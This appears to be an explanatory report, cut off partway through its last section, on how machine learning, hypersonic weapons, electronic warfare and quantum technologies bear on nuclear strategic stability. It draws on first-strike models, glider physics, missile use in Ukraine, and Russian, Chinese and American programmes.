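# Military AI combined with hypersonic weapons, electronic warfare and quantum computing: effects on strategic stability

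## What do strategic stability, hypersonic weapons, electronic warfare and quantum computing mean?

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no good reason to use nuclear weapons first, even in a crisis. The idea took shape in the 1950s, when American strategists worried that the United States and the Soviet Union could end up in a nuclear war that neither wanted, because each feared that the other was about to strike. Hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare, quantum computers and sensors, and the machine learning that armed forces are combining with them now raise similar worries. Whether these technologies make nuclear war more likely depends partly on what they can do and partly on what prevents nuclear war, which specialists have never settled.

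### Stability and its parts

Rivals have a stable strategic relationship when they deter each other and neither has a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. This is the standard account, as given in *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026), the opening essay of a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*. Stability normally depends on both sides having a second-strike capability, meaning that each can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The number of warheads is a poor measure of this capability. A country with 1,000 missiles has only 50 left for retaliation if an attacker can destroy 95 per cent of them, while a country with 100 missiles keeps them all if the attacker cannot find any.

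Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, list five ways to secure a second strike. A state can build more weapons than an attacker could destroy, conceal them, keep them moving, harden their silos, or loosen central control so that lower-level commanders can launch them. In their view, none of these makes a force invulnerable. Loosening control also increases the risk of a mistaken launch, because more people are able to launch.

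Counterforce attacks threaten an opponent's second strike by targeting its nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. A government may want counterforce weapons to protect its own cities if war comes, by destroying enemy missiles before they launch. But its opponent sees that the same weapons would be just as useful for a disarming surprise attack. Strategists therefore often worry more about an accurate missile that can hit silos than about a crude one that can only hit cities. Firing the crude missile first gains its owner nothing, because the enemy's forces remain intact.

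One way to respond to the threat of a counterforce strike is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. This protects the missiles from being destroyed before they can be used, but it also means a false alarm could start a war. Trinkunas and Lin trace the American launch-on-warning posture to land-based missiles in fixed silos, which a first strike could destroy. They argue that if the United States relied on submarines and aircraft instead, it could wait until enemy warheads had verifiably landed.

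Two parts of strategic stability recur in the literature. Crisis stability concerns the pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Arms-race stability, which Ellison and colleagues call "deterrence stability", concerns the pressure to build more or different weapons in peacetime. The United States Institute of Peace's *Sustaining the Nuclear Peace* (2025), the report of a bipartisan American study group, traces both to the early Cold War. Leaders learned from the crises over Berlin and Cuba that a confrontation becomes more dangerous when one side thinks it is vulnerable to a crippling first strike. The build-up of arsenals that followed raised the fear that one side would gain a temporary advantage and try to exploit it.

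The same decision can improve crisis stability and weaken arms-race stability. A country that puts more missiles on hidden submarines has less reason to fire early in a crisis, but its rival may respond by building more. Arms-race stability looks weak at present. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) records that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without agreed limits for the first time in over 50 years. It also cites estimates that China's arsenal doubled between 2020 and 2025.

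There is no universally accepted definition of strategic stability. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a historical essay in the same roundtable, finds that early strategists already meant different things by "stability", depending on their discipline. The United States Institute of Peace group includes political relations in its definition, under which a relationship is stable when neither side sees a compelling need or a viable opportunity to advance its interests by force at the expense of the other's vital interests. The relationship could therefore deteriorate even if both sides had perfectly secure arsenals, for instance because one was tempted to use a regional military advantage. The narrower definition is easier to apply to a particular weapon, but the broader one is probably closer to how wars start.

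### A simple model of striking first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear of attack could reinforce itself even between two rational players. In the familiar example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) quantified the point at which such fear leads to attack, which he called the "critical risk".

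A stripped-down version goes as follows. A leader reckons that being struck first would cost S, that striking first would cost F (the enemy's surviving weapons would still retaliate), and that peace costs nothing. The leader believes that the rival will attack with probability r. Striking costs F for certain. Waiting costs S with probability r and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is r × S. Striking is the cheaper choice when

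r × S > F, or equivalently r > F/S.

Suppose, for illustration, that S is 100 and F is 90, because most of the rival's missiles would survive and hit back. The threshold is then 0.9, so the leader should wait unless more than 90 per cent sure of being attacked. Now suppose that better sensors and faster missiles would let the leader destroy much of the rival's force on the ground, so that F falls to 40 and the threshold to 0.4. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 50 per cent would have waited before but would now strike, even though the rival's intentions have not changed.

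Not striking may also bring losses. Ellsberg's version leaves the value of not striking open and allows it to fall because of losses in a limited war or uprisings at home. If not striking brings a loss of C, the threshold becomes (F − C)/(S − C). With C at 20 and the other numbers as above, it drops from 0.4 to 0.25. A leader who is losing a conventional war therefore needs much less evidence of an impending attack before striking first, even if technology hasn't changed.

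A deployment meant to strengthen deterrence can backfire because the rival also weighs the consequences of striking first and of being struck first. Ellsberg analyzed a proposal to deter the Soviet Union by placing more missiles within range of it, unprotected and at fixed sites in Europe. Soviet forces could destroy these American missiles in a surprise attack, so they would add little to the retaliation Moscow would face if it struck first. But they would greatly increase the damage Moscow would suffer if it were struck first, and would make an American first strike more effective. Both countries' thresholds for striking first would therefore fall. Submarines and hardened or mobile missiles have the opposite effect because they survive to retaliate without adding much to a first strike.

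Schelling concluded that mutual fear of attack does not always spiral as the burglar story suggests. If two calculating players both know how likely each is to attack irrationally or by accident, their fears do not multiply. Either the basic danger is already large enough to make one of them strike, or both wait. Their fears do spiral once they rely on warning systems. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will demand less evidence before it treats a radar signal as an attack, so it misses fewer real attacks but acts on more false alarms. Its rival now faces a greater risk of mistaken attack and makes the same adjustment, and the cycle repeats even though both governments are responding sensibly.

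The model has been useful for comparing forces. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) assesses American and Soviet arsenals by the same comparison, weighing the consequences of striking first against the potential consequences of waiting. But nobody can measure F, S or r, and Ellsberg himself offered his framework as a source of useful questions rather than answers. He also listed reasons why an attack might come even when waiting appears better: the estimates could be wrong, circumstances could change, or someone could act on impulse or without authority. Another RAND study treats first-strike stability as the likelihood that nobody launches a large nuclear attack over a period such as the next 100 years. Small risks accumulate over that period, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack each year becomes a chance of nearly one in ten.

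A deeper problem with the model is its assumption that leaders choose rationally. Trinkunas and Lin cite psychological findings that people depart from rational choice in large and systematic ways, especially when surprised or short of time. An overconfident leader, for example, would set F too low.

### The four technologies

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples rather than by writing rules. To make a program that can tell a missile launcher from a lorry, engineers feed it thousands of labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The program can then sort new images far faster than a person could. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, lists intelligence and surveillance, logistics, cyber operations, command and control, and autonomous vehicles among the military uses of artificial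 intelligence. The method is weakest where examples are scarce, and Trinkunas and Lin note that nuclear crises provide very few. Developers can fill the gap with simulations and wargames, but the software may then learn the assumptions of whoever designed the game. Opponents also have a strong incentive to corrupt the data.

A hypersonic weapon flies at five times the speed of sound or more and can manoeuvre on the way to its target. The two main types are boost-glide missiles, in which a rocket releases a vehicle that glides through the upper atmosphere, and hypersonic cruise missiles, which have an engine that runs throughout the flight. Long-range ballistic missiles are also very fast, but they follow a largely predictable arc. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts disagree about the strategic effect of hypersonic weapons. Some think that short flight times and unpredictable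 paths could rush a government's response and leave it unsure what the missile is aimed at. Others see little effect, because Russia and China could already overwhelm American missile defences with salvos of ordinary intercontinental missiles. In the model, a weapon matters to the extent that it changes F, S or r, and it may change them very little against a country that was already open to attack.

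Electronic warfare is the use of radio and radar energy to detect, jam or deceive an opponent's signals, and to protect one's own. A radar sends out pulses and times the echoes. An opponent can listen to the pulses to identify and locate the radar, drown the echoes in noise, or send back false echoes so that an aircraft appears where there is none. Similar methods work against radio links and satellite navigation, whose signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Defenders respond by changing frequency or narrowing the beam, and attackers adapt in turn. Electronic warfare matters for nuclear forces because early-warning radars and many of the links that carry launch orders also use the radio spectrum.

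A quantum computer stores information in qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, whereas a qubit can be in a weighted combination of both. Describing n qubits together can take 2ⁿ weights, or about a quadrillion for 50 qubits. Measuring the qubits yields only one string of ordinary bits, so an algorithm has to make the weights of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up. Researchers know how to do that for only certain problems. One of them is factoring large numbers, which would break some of the encryption in wide use. Quantum sensors are a separate technology that uses the sensitivity of quantum states to measure quantities such as motion and magnetic fields. The Congressional Research Service notes that they could in theory improve submarine detection enough to make the oceans "transparent", and could allow navigation without satellites. In practice, the same sensitivity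 is also an obstacle, because slight movements or changes in temperature can disrupt a quantum state.

### Three routes to instability

These technologies could most directly weaken strategic stability by exposing nuclear forces to attack. Trinkunas and Lin describe how global surveillance with artificial intelligence could combine with long-range drones and very fast munitions to put mobile missiles and submarines at some additional risk. That would lower F for the attacker. F could fall further if the attack were non-nuclear, because the attacker might expect the victim to hesitate before answering conventional weapons with nuclear ones. Most of the victim's options are alarming. It could launch on warning, lower its threshold for nuclear use, or authorize field commanders to fire on their own. This could happen even if the forces are not actually vulnerable because, as Ellison and colleagues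 observe, a government may conclude from a rival's pursuit of these technologies that the rival is preparing a first strike.

Faster weapons also leave leaders less time to decide, while better sensors give them more data to review in that time. Trinkunas and Lin cite evidence that intense time pressure lowers the quality of human judgment and pushes people towards mental shortcuts. In the model, r is whatever the leader believes at the moment of choice, and someone needs time to check that belief.

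The remaining route is a misread attack, in which r jumps without good reason. Many satellites, communication networks and missile types serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a strike meant to win a conventional battle can look like the start of a nuclear one. Machines can also be wrong, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, makes their errors harder to notice. False alarms can have trivial causes. Trinkunas and Lin retell an example from the political scientist Scott Sagan. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off an intruder alert that spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, announcing war. An officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft took off.

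These routes can reinforce one another. A country that fears losing its missiles in an attack may adopt launch on warning, which leaves less time to decide and makes a misread signal far more dangerous.

These arguments all assume that weapons and warning systems can push governments into wars they do not want, and Gavin doubts that this has happened often. Early strategists used Pearl Harbor as their model of surprise attack and July 1914 as their model of accidental war. Historians now mostly see the First World War as the result of deliberate political choices, and American officials knew in 1941 that their demands on Japan made war very likely, even if the place of the attack surprised them. Until quite recently, China also did not seem especially anxious about facing two rivals with much larger arsenals, which is odd if the balance is as delicate as some Cold War theorists believed.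 Gavin's history gives good reason to distrust any account that leaves out politics. It is less reassuring about nuclear weapons, because even one war started by a false alarm could be catastrophic, and the absence of such a war from a short record proves little.

His other objection is that governments do not always want stability. During the Berlin crisis in 1961, Schelling himself advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of general war rather than to win battles. The United States also wanted to deter attacks on distant allies, and a country that fully accepts its own vulnerability cannot easily convince others that it would use nuclear weapons to defend them. So the United States kept buying counterforce weapons, including after the arms control treaties of 1972. A government may therefore want a technology because it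 weakens a rival's second strike, the same effect that worries strategists.

### How the same technologies could help

Better sensors can destabilize a crisis, but they can also help stabilize it by giving leaders a more accurate picture of the threat. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that surveillance from space gives leaders more time to understand what is happening, and that additional detection networks could reduce the danger from hypersonic missiles arriving from an unexpected direction, such as over the South Pole. Large numbers of small satellites would be harder to blind than a few big ones. Machine learning might help analysts find meaningful signals in large amounts of data, and spying on an opponent's networks might show that no attack is coming.

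Deception could protect nuclear forces too. If a defender can feed false data to an attacker's sensors, or corrupt the examples the attacker's software learned from, the attacker can no longer be confident of finding every missile, and striking first becomes riskier again. Precise conventional weapons give a leader under attack an option besides surrendering or using nuclear weapons. But these weapons could also threaten a rival's nuclear forces, so the benefit depends heavily on what they target. Trinkunas and Lin present these as possibilities, and describe the roundtable's contributors as pessimistic about the short to medium term.

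According to the stability-instability paradox, when two rivals are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each has more freedom to start a smaller conflict. Trinkunas and Lin give the example of Pakistan, whose nuclear weapons have so far deterred major Indian retaliation for attacks by armed groups that Pakistan sponsors. Gavin infers that strategic stability could produce more crises, and that how dangerous these are depends on how likely one thinks a limited fight is to escalate by accident.

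The war in Ukraine is the main recent evidence, and it can support either optimism or pessimism. Russia has used hypersonic weapons and made nuclear threats, Ukraine has used long-range drones against Russian oil infrastructure and the Black Sea fleet, and Western governments have supplied weapons and intelligence, but nobody has used nuclear weapons so far. Trinkunas and Lin tentatively read this as a sign that new technologies can be militarily useful below the nuclear threshold. But they also report that the Biden administration was seriously concerned in autumn 2022 that Russia would use battlefield nuclear weapons. Because Ukraine has no nuclear forces for Russia to fear or destroy, the war is weaker evidence about a direct fight between two nuclear powers, each with some ability to threaten the other's arsenal.

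## How do hypersonic weapons fly, and how have they performed in war?

Hypersonic weapons fly faster than Mach 5, or five times the speed of sound, but so does any ballistic missile with a range of more than a few hundred kilometres. Tracy (2026), in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, another essay in the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, says hypersonic weapons differ in their use of lift. A rocket launches a ballistic warhead, which then coasts along an arc, much of it above the atmosphere. A hypersonic weapon stays in the atmosphere for much of its flight and holds itself up by pushing air downwards, as an aeroplane does. Lift extends its range and lets it turn on the way.

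The engine of a hypersonic cruise missile takes oxygen from the air, and current fuels limit it to about Mach 10. A boost-glide missile can start much faster, but its unpowered glider slows down all the way to the target.

Hypersonic weapons overlap with ballistic missiles, because some ballistic missiles carry manoeuvring re-entry vehicles, which are warheads that steer with aerodynamic forces late in flight. The United States has been developing and testing these vehicles for decades.

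### What gliding costs

David Wright and Cameron Tracy, who analyse new weapons independently of governments, simulated hypersonic flight using data from the HTV-2, a glider the US military flew in the early 2010s. It was designed to glide up to 7,600 km from a starting speed of Mach 20. They published their results in *The Physics and Hype of Hypersonic Weapons* (Scientific American, 2021).

The main obstacle is drag, which grows with the square of speed. A glider at Mach 20 faces 400 times the drag it would at Mach 1 and loses energy 8,000 times faster, because the rate of energy loss grows with the cube of speed. Lift also grows with the square of speed, but producing lift always produces more drag. Engineers therefore judge a glider by its lift-to-drag ratio (L/D). An ordinary aircraft can reach 15 or more, while the HTV-2 glider reached 2.6.

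A standard approximation shows how this ratio limits range:

R ≈ ½ × (L/D) × 6,370 km × ln[1 / (1 − v²/v₀²)]

Here 6,370 km is Earth's radius, v is the speed at the start of the glide and v₀ is the speed of a low orbit, about 7.9 km per second. The logarithm rises steeply near orbital speed because Earth's surface then curves away beneath the glider almost as fast as the glider falls, so it needs little lift and has little drag. Slower gliders therefore have much shorter ranges. If Mach 1 is taken as 300 metres per second, as Wright and Tracy do, a glider with HTV-2's lift-to-drag ratio travels about 7,100 km if it starts at Mach 20, 3,200 km at Mach 15 and only 370 km at Mach 5.5, close to Wright and Tracy's own figures.

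Heat is the other big problem. Above Mach 10, the leading edges can stay hotter than 2,000 kelvins for long periods, and the surrounding air molecules break up into atoms that can eat away the surface. Wright and Tracy calculate that even improving the vehicle's shape enough to raise its lift-to-drag ratio from 2.6 to 6 would lower the surface temperature by at most 15 per cent.

Turning also reduces a glider's speed and range. To turn by 30 degrees at Mach 15, a glider has to build up a sideways speed of about Mach 7.5 while staying aloft. It can get the extra lift by dipping about 2.5 km into denser air. The turn takes about seven minutes, along an arc with a radius of some 4,000 km, and the glider loses about Mach 1.3 in speed and 450 km of the 3,000 km it could otherwise have flown. It can still switch to another target or go around a defended area, but it can't weave across a continent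 as popularly imagined.

Whether a glider arrives sooner than a ballistic missile depends on the missile's path. Ballistic missiles usually follow the path that needs the least energy, which is long because it climbs very high. On a lower, flatter path, called a depressed trajectory, a ballistic missile can cover the same distance as fast as a glider or faster, because it still spends most of the flight above the thick air.

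### How much warning is left

Flying low does hide a glider from radars on the ground. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so Earth's curvature blocks the view of anything below the horizon. A common approximation for the greatest distance at which a radar can see a target is

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. For a radar on the ground, h₁ is roughly zero. A glider at an altitude of 40 km comes into view at 4.12 × √40,000, or about 820 km. A ballistic warhead at 1,000 km comes into view at 4.12 × √1,000,000, or 4,120 km. The second answer is somewhat too large, because the approximation assumes heights much smaller than Earth's radius. Straight-line geometry gives about 3,700 km.

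At that altitude, HTV-2 would fly at about Mach 15, or 4.5 km per second, and cover 820 km in about three minutes. A warhead averaging 6 km per second would need about ten minutes to cover 3,700 km. Wright and Tracy give shorter radar detection distances, about 500 km for the glider and 3,500 km for the warhead, which roughly fit a radar that cannot scan lower than two or three degrees above the horizon. At 500 km, the glider would be less than two minutes away. Putting the radar on an aircraft at 10 km would extend its line of sight by about 410 km, adding about a minute and a half of warning.

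The loss of warning is smaller than these numbers suggest, because radar is usually not the first sensor to detect an attack. Large rockets launch both gliders and ballistic warheads, and infrared sensors on early-warning satellites can detect the exhaust. A glider that covers 7,000 km at an average of 4 km per second flies for nearly half an hour. A government that detects the launch has most of that time as warning, even if its radars detect the glider only at the end.

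Wright and Tracy calculate that American satellites already in orbit in 2021 could also detect a glider's own heat and track it over most of the hypersonic speed range. A glider might avoid detection by flying below about Mach 6, but it could then travel only a few hundred kilometres, and short-range interceptors would have a better chance of hitting it. A hypersonic cruise missile could fly at such speeds for longer, but it would be vulnerable to the same interceptors.

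Satellites are less good at showing where the weapon is going. A ballistic missile's arc reveals its approximate target early, while a glider can keep several targets within reach for much of its flight. Defenders therefore have to track it continuously, and armed forces are applying machine learning to that task. Only some countries have the satellites, and Wright and Tracy mention those of the United States and Russia.

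Gliders also fly too low for some missile defences to reach. The American interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, including the Ground-based Midcourse Defense and the ship-based SM-3, work above the atmosphere. Systems such as Patriot work inside the atmosphere, but each protects an area only tens of kilometres across. A Patriot interceptor flies at up to Mach 6, and a faster weapon could probably outmanoeuvre it. A hypersonic missile is therefore easier to hit if it has slowed down by the time it nears its target.

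### Kinzhal and Tsirkon in Ukraine

Before 2022, senior Russian and American officials described hypersonic weapons as unstoppable. Vladimir Putin said in 2018 that Avangard, Russia's intercontinental glider, was "absolutely invulnerable to any air or missile defense system". General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told senators in 2020 that "there is no defense against hypersonic."

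Russia first tested such claims in war with Kinzhal, an Iskander-M ballistic missile adapted for launch from aircraft. Tracy estimates that it can fly about 500 km after release, with a top speed between Mach 5 and Mach 10. Some analysts call it aeroballistic rather than hypersonic because it may be unable to glide or manoeuvre much. In March 2022 Russia fired Kinzhals at two Ukrainian supply depots, though ordinary missiles could have had a similar effect. President Biden said that the weapon made little difference except that it was "almost impossible to stop".

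On 4 May 2023 a Patriot battery shot down a Kinzhal over Kyiv, and twelve days later Ukraine reported stopping a volley of six. These early successes used a version of the Patriot interceptor first deployed in the late 1990s. Ukraine has since reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts to intercept Kinzhals, which Tracy considers similar to or better than Patriot's performance against Iraq's primitive Scud missiles in 1991. After three years of full-scale war, the Ukrainian air force's total stood at 40 Kinzhals shot down, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine downs almost 100 ballistic missiles, 40 Kinzhals since invasion*.

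American officials changed their account accordingly. Heath Collins, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the United States had already fielded defences against hypersonic weapons in their last phase of flight. He described interception during the glide only as "feasible".

By the end of 2024, Ukraine had reportedly stopped slightly more than a third of the Tsirkon (also spelled Zircon) missiles that Russia had fired at it, though they were supposed to be harder to stop. Russia describes Tsirkon as a hypersonic cruise missile with a speed of Mach 9 and a range of over 1,000 km. It probably first used the missile in February 2024, against Kyiv. Ukrainian media reported that air defences shot down both Tsirkons fired the following month. A Ukrainian air force spokesman explained that the missiles slow down as they dive through dense air, which brings them within reach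 of Patriot and the French-Italian SAMP/T.

Russia has since begun firing Tsirkons regularly. It fired three in January 2026 and Ukraine stopped none, according to Kyiv Post's analysis of air force records. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, dates regular use to February. On the night of 2 June, Russia fired eight Tsirkons and 33 Iskander-Ms. Ukraine shot down 11 of the 41, according to Euromaidan Press' *Year ago, Russia fired 28 ballistic missiles in month at Ukraine*. It shot down about half of a similar salvo on 15 June.

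Most published interception rates combine Tsirkon and Kinzhal with Iskander-M, and they vary widely. The foundation puts Ukraine's rate for ballistic missiles at nearly 40 per cent in January 2026, 30 per cent in February and 17 per cent in April. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted nearly 90% of aerial threats* gives 40 per cent for large attacks in June. President Zelensky claimed 60 per cent for a single attack on Kyiv in late September, according to Militarnyi's *Zelensky* (2026). Yet NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports 26 interceptions for September to November as a whole.

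The autumn figure of 8 per cent is rough because it is based on open-source researchers' estimate of 331 launches, cited in 24 Канал's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російської балістики за три місяці* (2026). The air force does not always publish the number of launches. After a mass attack on 20 November, it withheld the total for Tsirkons and ballistic missiles, as Rannou (2026) notes in *Russian attacks kill 12, injure 82 across Ukraine over past day*.

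The interception figures are also slightly inconsistent. Ukrinform's *Cили оборони у вересні знищили понад 4700 російських повітряних цілей* lists eight Tsirkons and eight Iskander-type missiles intercepted in September, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists one Tsirkon and 11 Iskander-type missiles. That makes 28 by the end of October. Adding the three that Ukraine reported stopping on 20 November gives 31, or about 9 per cent of the estimated launches, so the conclusion hardly changes.

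Ukraine has been short of interceptors, and a missile that nobody shoots at lowers the interception rate as much as one that evades an interceptor, so the decline can't be attributed to the missiles' performance alone. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung suggests that heavy American use of interceptors in the war with Iran contributed to April's poor result. Russia is also firing more missiles. Euromaidan Press counts 28 ballistic launches in January 2025 and 91 in January 2026. Russian engineering may also have played a part. Army Recognition's *Ukraine reports high interception rate against Russian Iskander and Kinzhal missiles* refers to earlier months when the rate fell to single digits as Russian upgrades took effect.

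Whatever the mix of causes, ordinary Iskanders also benefited. In September Ukraine shot down as many Tsirkons as Iskander-type missiles, although Russia had fired four to six times as many Iskanders as Tsirkons in the two big June attacks. This gives little reason to think that Tsirkon is harder to shoot down, though Russia may have aimed more of its Tsirkons at places with Patriot batteries. The claim that no defence existed was wrong, but that may make little practical difference to a country with too few interceptors.

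Tsirkon may not be what Russia says it is. Ukraine's military intelligence agency concluded in August 2026 that it is a solid-fuelled missile that flies a quasi-ballistic path, is slower than previously believed, and carries a smaller warhead than a cheap Russian cruise missile, as Rushton (2026) reports in *Ukraine's military intelligence reveals capabilities of Russian Zircon missiles*. The agency has an obvious interest in playing down the weapon. But if the agency is right, Ukraine has not yet faced a missile that clearly depends on sustained lift, and Ukraine's successes are weak evidence of how Patriot would perform against a true glider.

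### Oreshnik

Oreshnik is a ballistic missile that carries six warheads and has a range of up to several thousand kilometres. Tracy points out that it lacks the ability to glide or manoeuvre that defines hypersonic weapons, although Putin called it hypersonic and many news reports repeated the label. Missiles of this range were a familiar Cold War weapon until a 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States and Russia suspended the treaty in 2019.

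Russia has used the Oreshnik missile three times. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia carries out massive attack on Kyiv region, including Oreshnik missile strike* (2026) lists strikes on Dnipro in November 2024, the Lviv region in January 2026 and Bila Tserkva, near Kyiv, in May 2026. Mukhina's *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (2026) reports that the count was still three in September, when a Russian lawmaker threatened a fourth strike.

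The Dnipro strike reportedly did limited damage. CSIS, an American research institute, estimates that the Lviv missile flew about 1,450 km. Militarnyi's *Russia Claims Oreshnik Ballistic Missile Strike on Suburb of Lviv* reports that Ukraine declared a missile threat about 17 minutes before it hit, and that the air force measured its speed at about 13,000 km/h on a ballistic path. ACLED's *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) calls the attack, which hit about 60 km from the Polish border, a dummy strike meant to signal to the West. FDD's Long War Journal's *Russia uses new Oreshnik missile for second time in Ukraine* (2026) also judges that the intended effect was more psychological than military.

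Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, and Russia stationed some of the missiles in Belarus in December 2025. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tests Space-Interceptor Weapons to Stop Russia’s Oreshnik Missiles* describes Ukrainian work on interceptors that would hit it above the atmosphere. But older ballistic missiles could match its range, speed and nuclear capability.

### What the three countries have fielded

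Russia and China are ahead of the United States in deploying hypersonic weapons. *The imperative for hypersonic strike weapons and counterhypersonic defenses* (White, 2026), an Atlantic Council task force report, lists Avangard, Kinzhal and Tsirkon among Russia's fielded weapons and the DF-17 glider among China's. China also showed hypersonic cruise missiles at a recent parade, and in 2021 it tested a system that enters orbit for part of its flight. The United States had no operational hypersonic weapon as of late October 2026, according to *How US hypersonic missile program compares to Russia, China as deal struck* (Cook, 2026).

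| Country | Weapon | Type | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Avangard | Intercontinental boost-glide, nuclear | Fielded |
| Russia | Kinzhal | Air-launched, close to ballistic | Fielded, used since 2022 |
| Russia | Tsirkon | Cruise, according to Russia; quasi-ballistic, according to Ukraine | Fielded, used since 2024 |
| China | DF-17 | Intermediate-range boost-glide | Fielded |
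| United States | Dark Eagle | Ground-launched boost-glide, about 2,700 km | Not yet operational |
| United States | Conventional Prompt Strike | Dark Eagle's missile on ships and submarines | In development |
| United States | ARRW | Air-launched boost-glide, about 1,600 km | Production contract signed |
| United States | HACM | Air-launched cruise | In development |

The American programmes have moved slowly. White described Dark Eagle as ready for fielding in February 2026, but eight months later it was still not operational. Its deployment is more than three years late, according to a Bloomberg report based on a US Army statement and relayed by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *美空军与洛马签署6.94亿美元高超音速导弹生产合同* (2026).

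The Air Force's ARRW began in 2018 with a $480 million contract. It completed a successful series of flight tests in 2024, but the Air Force decided not to field it. The Trump administration revived it, and in late September 2026 the Air Force awarded Lockheed Martin $694 million to produce and field it (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force awards Lockheed Martin $694M hypersonic missile production contract*). The Air Force has not disclosed how many missiles this will buy, so outsiders cannot calculate the price per missile. White concedes that the first American weapons cost more than established missiles, because engineers developed them quickly as prototypes rather than designing them for cheap mass production.

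Russia seems to have less trouble with quantity. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung expects it to build about 960 Kinzhals, Tsirkons and Iskander-Ms in 2026. The Kinzhal and Iskander-M are both Iskander variants, and the Tsirkon may be nearly ballistic too, so the figure is better evidence of Russia's capacity to build missiles than of any mastery of gliding flight.

The three countries also want the weapons for different reasons. After the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and built defences against long-range missiles, Russia and later China looked for ways past them. Wright and Tracy regard Russian and Chinese hypersonic weapons as one result. American programmes grew out of a wish to hit distant targets quickly without nuclear warheads.

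### The case that they matter

White, who ran the Pentagon's hypersonics effort from 2018 to 2023, bases his case for hypersonic weapons on a war against China or Russia rather than on Ukraine. Both countries have built dense air defences and large numbers of fast missiles that threaten American bases and aircraft carriers. The United States has traditionally responded with subsonic cruise missiles, which are slow and vulnerable to those defences. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h needs about three hours to cover 2,700 km, the range of the hypersonic Dark Eagle, and a mobile launcher may have fired and driven away by then. A hypersonic missile would cover that distance in minutes. White wants enough of them to destroy launchers, radars and command posts early in a war so that older weapons can get through.

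White's argument is partly convincing. Speed matters against a moving target, and nothing in the Ukrainian record contradicts that. White also acknowledges the weak point, that a fast missile is useless without a network that can find the target and pass on its position in time.

His case for a "hypersonic gap" is weaker. His count of many hundreds of high-speed weapons fielded by Russia and China includes ballistic missiles such as China's DF-21 and DF-26. By that measure, the US gap is in fast medium-range missiles generally, partly because the 1987 treaty banned ground-launched ones for three decades. Hypersonic gliders are only one way to fill it. Wright and Tracy argue that shorter-range gliders are virtually indistinguishable from ballistic missiles with manoeuvring warheads on depressed trajectories. In 2018 the Pentagon chose a conical glider derived from an experimental 1970s manoeuvring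 warhead, accepting less range and agility in return for lower technical risk.

White also has a possible conflict of interest. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor for Dark Eagle and ARRW, helped fund the task force and is a client of his consultancy. The report discloses both ties, and the Atlantic Council says it keeps control of the report's conclusions. Tracy is an author of both the sceptical analysis of the physics and the sceptical assessment of the war, so the two are not independent.

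Strategic stability may depend less on whether a weapon is a glider or a fast ballistic missile than on what it targets. White presents hypersonic weapons as a deterrent and as an extra step a president could take before using nuclear weapons. But they would be most valuable for striking missile launchers, and the command posts that control them, before the enemy fires. In the simple model of striking first, this use lowers F, the cost of attacking, and gives the owner of the launchers a reason to use them early.

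## What does machine learning add to hypersonic weapons and to defences against them?

Machine learning mainly adds faster calculation, which can help engineers design a hypersonic missile, help the missile steer, and help a defender predict where it is going. It does not reduce the drag and heat that limit a glider. Nearly all the public evidence comes from computer simulations, and a steering program that succeeds thousands of times in a simulator can still fail in flight because the simulator left out something important.

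### Designing and steering a missile

Engineers predict the forces and heat on a hypersonic vehicle by dividing the air around it into millions of small cells and solving the equations of fluid flow in each. One run covers one combination of speed, altitude and angle. If a team wants results for 2,000 combinations and each run takes six hours, the work takes 500 days on one machine. The team could instead run 200 combinations in 50 days and train a neural network on the results to estimate the other 1,800 almost instantly.

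Such approximations work well close to their training examples but can be badly wrong elsewhere. Gaudet (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* that heating deforms the airframe and control surfaces during hypersonic flight, so the real aerodynamics can differ substantially from what the designers assumed. A network trained on those assumptions will reproduce their errors, so engineers still need flight tests, even though the network saves time.

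Steering programs mostly use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those whose outcomes score well. This is difficult because a hypersonic vehicle has little room for error. Its heating rate is commonly approximated as proportional to the square root of air density times the cube of speed. Descending into air four times as dense doubles the heating rate, while losing a fifth of the vehicle's speed roughly halves it. A vehicle that dives too early can reach a point where every available action breaks a heat or load limit.

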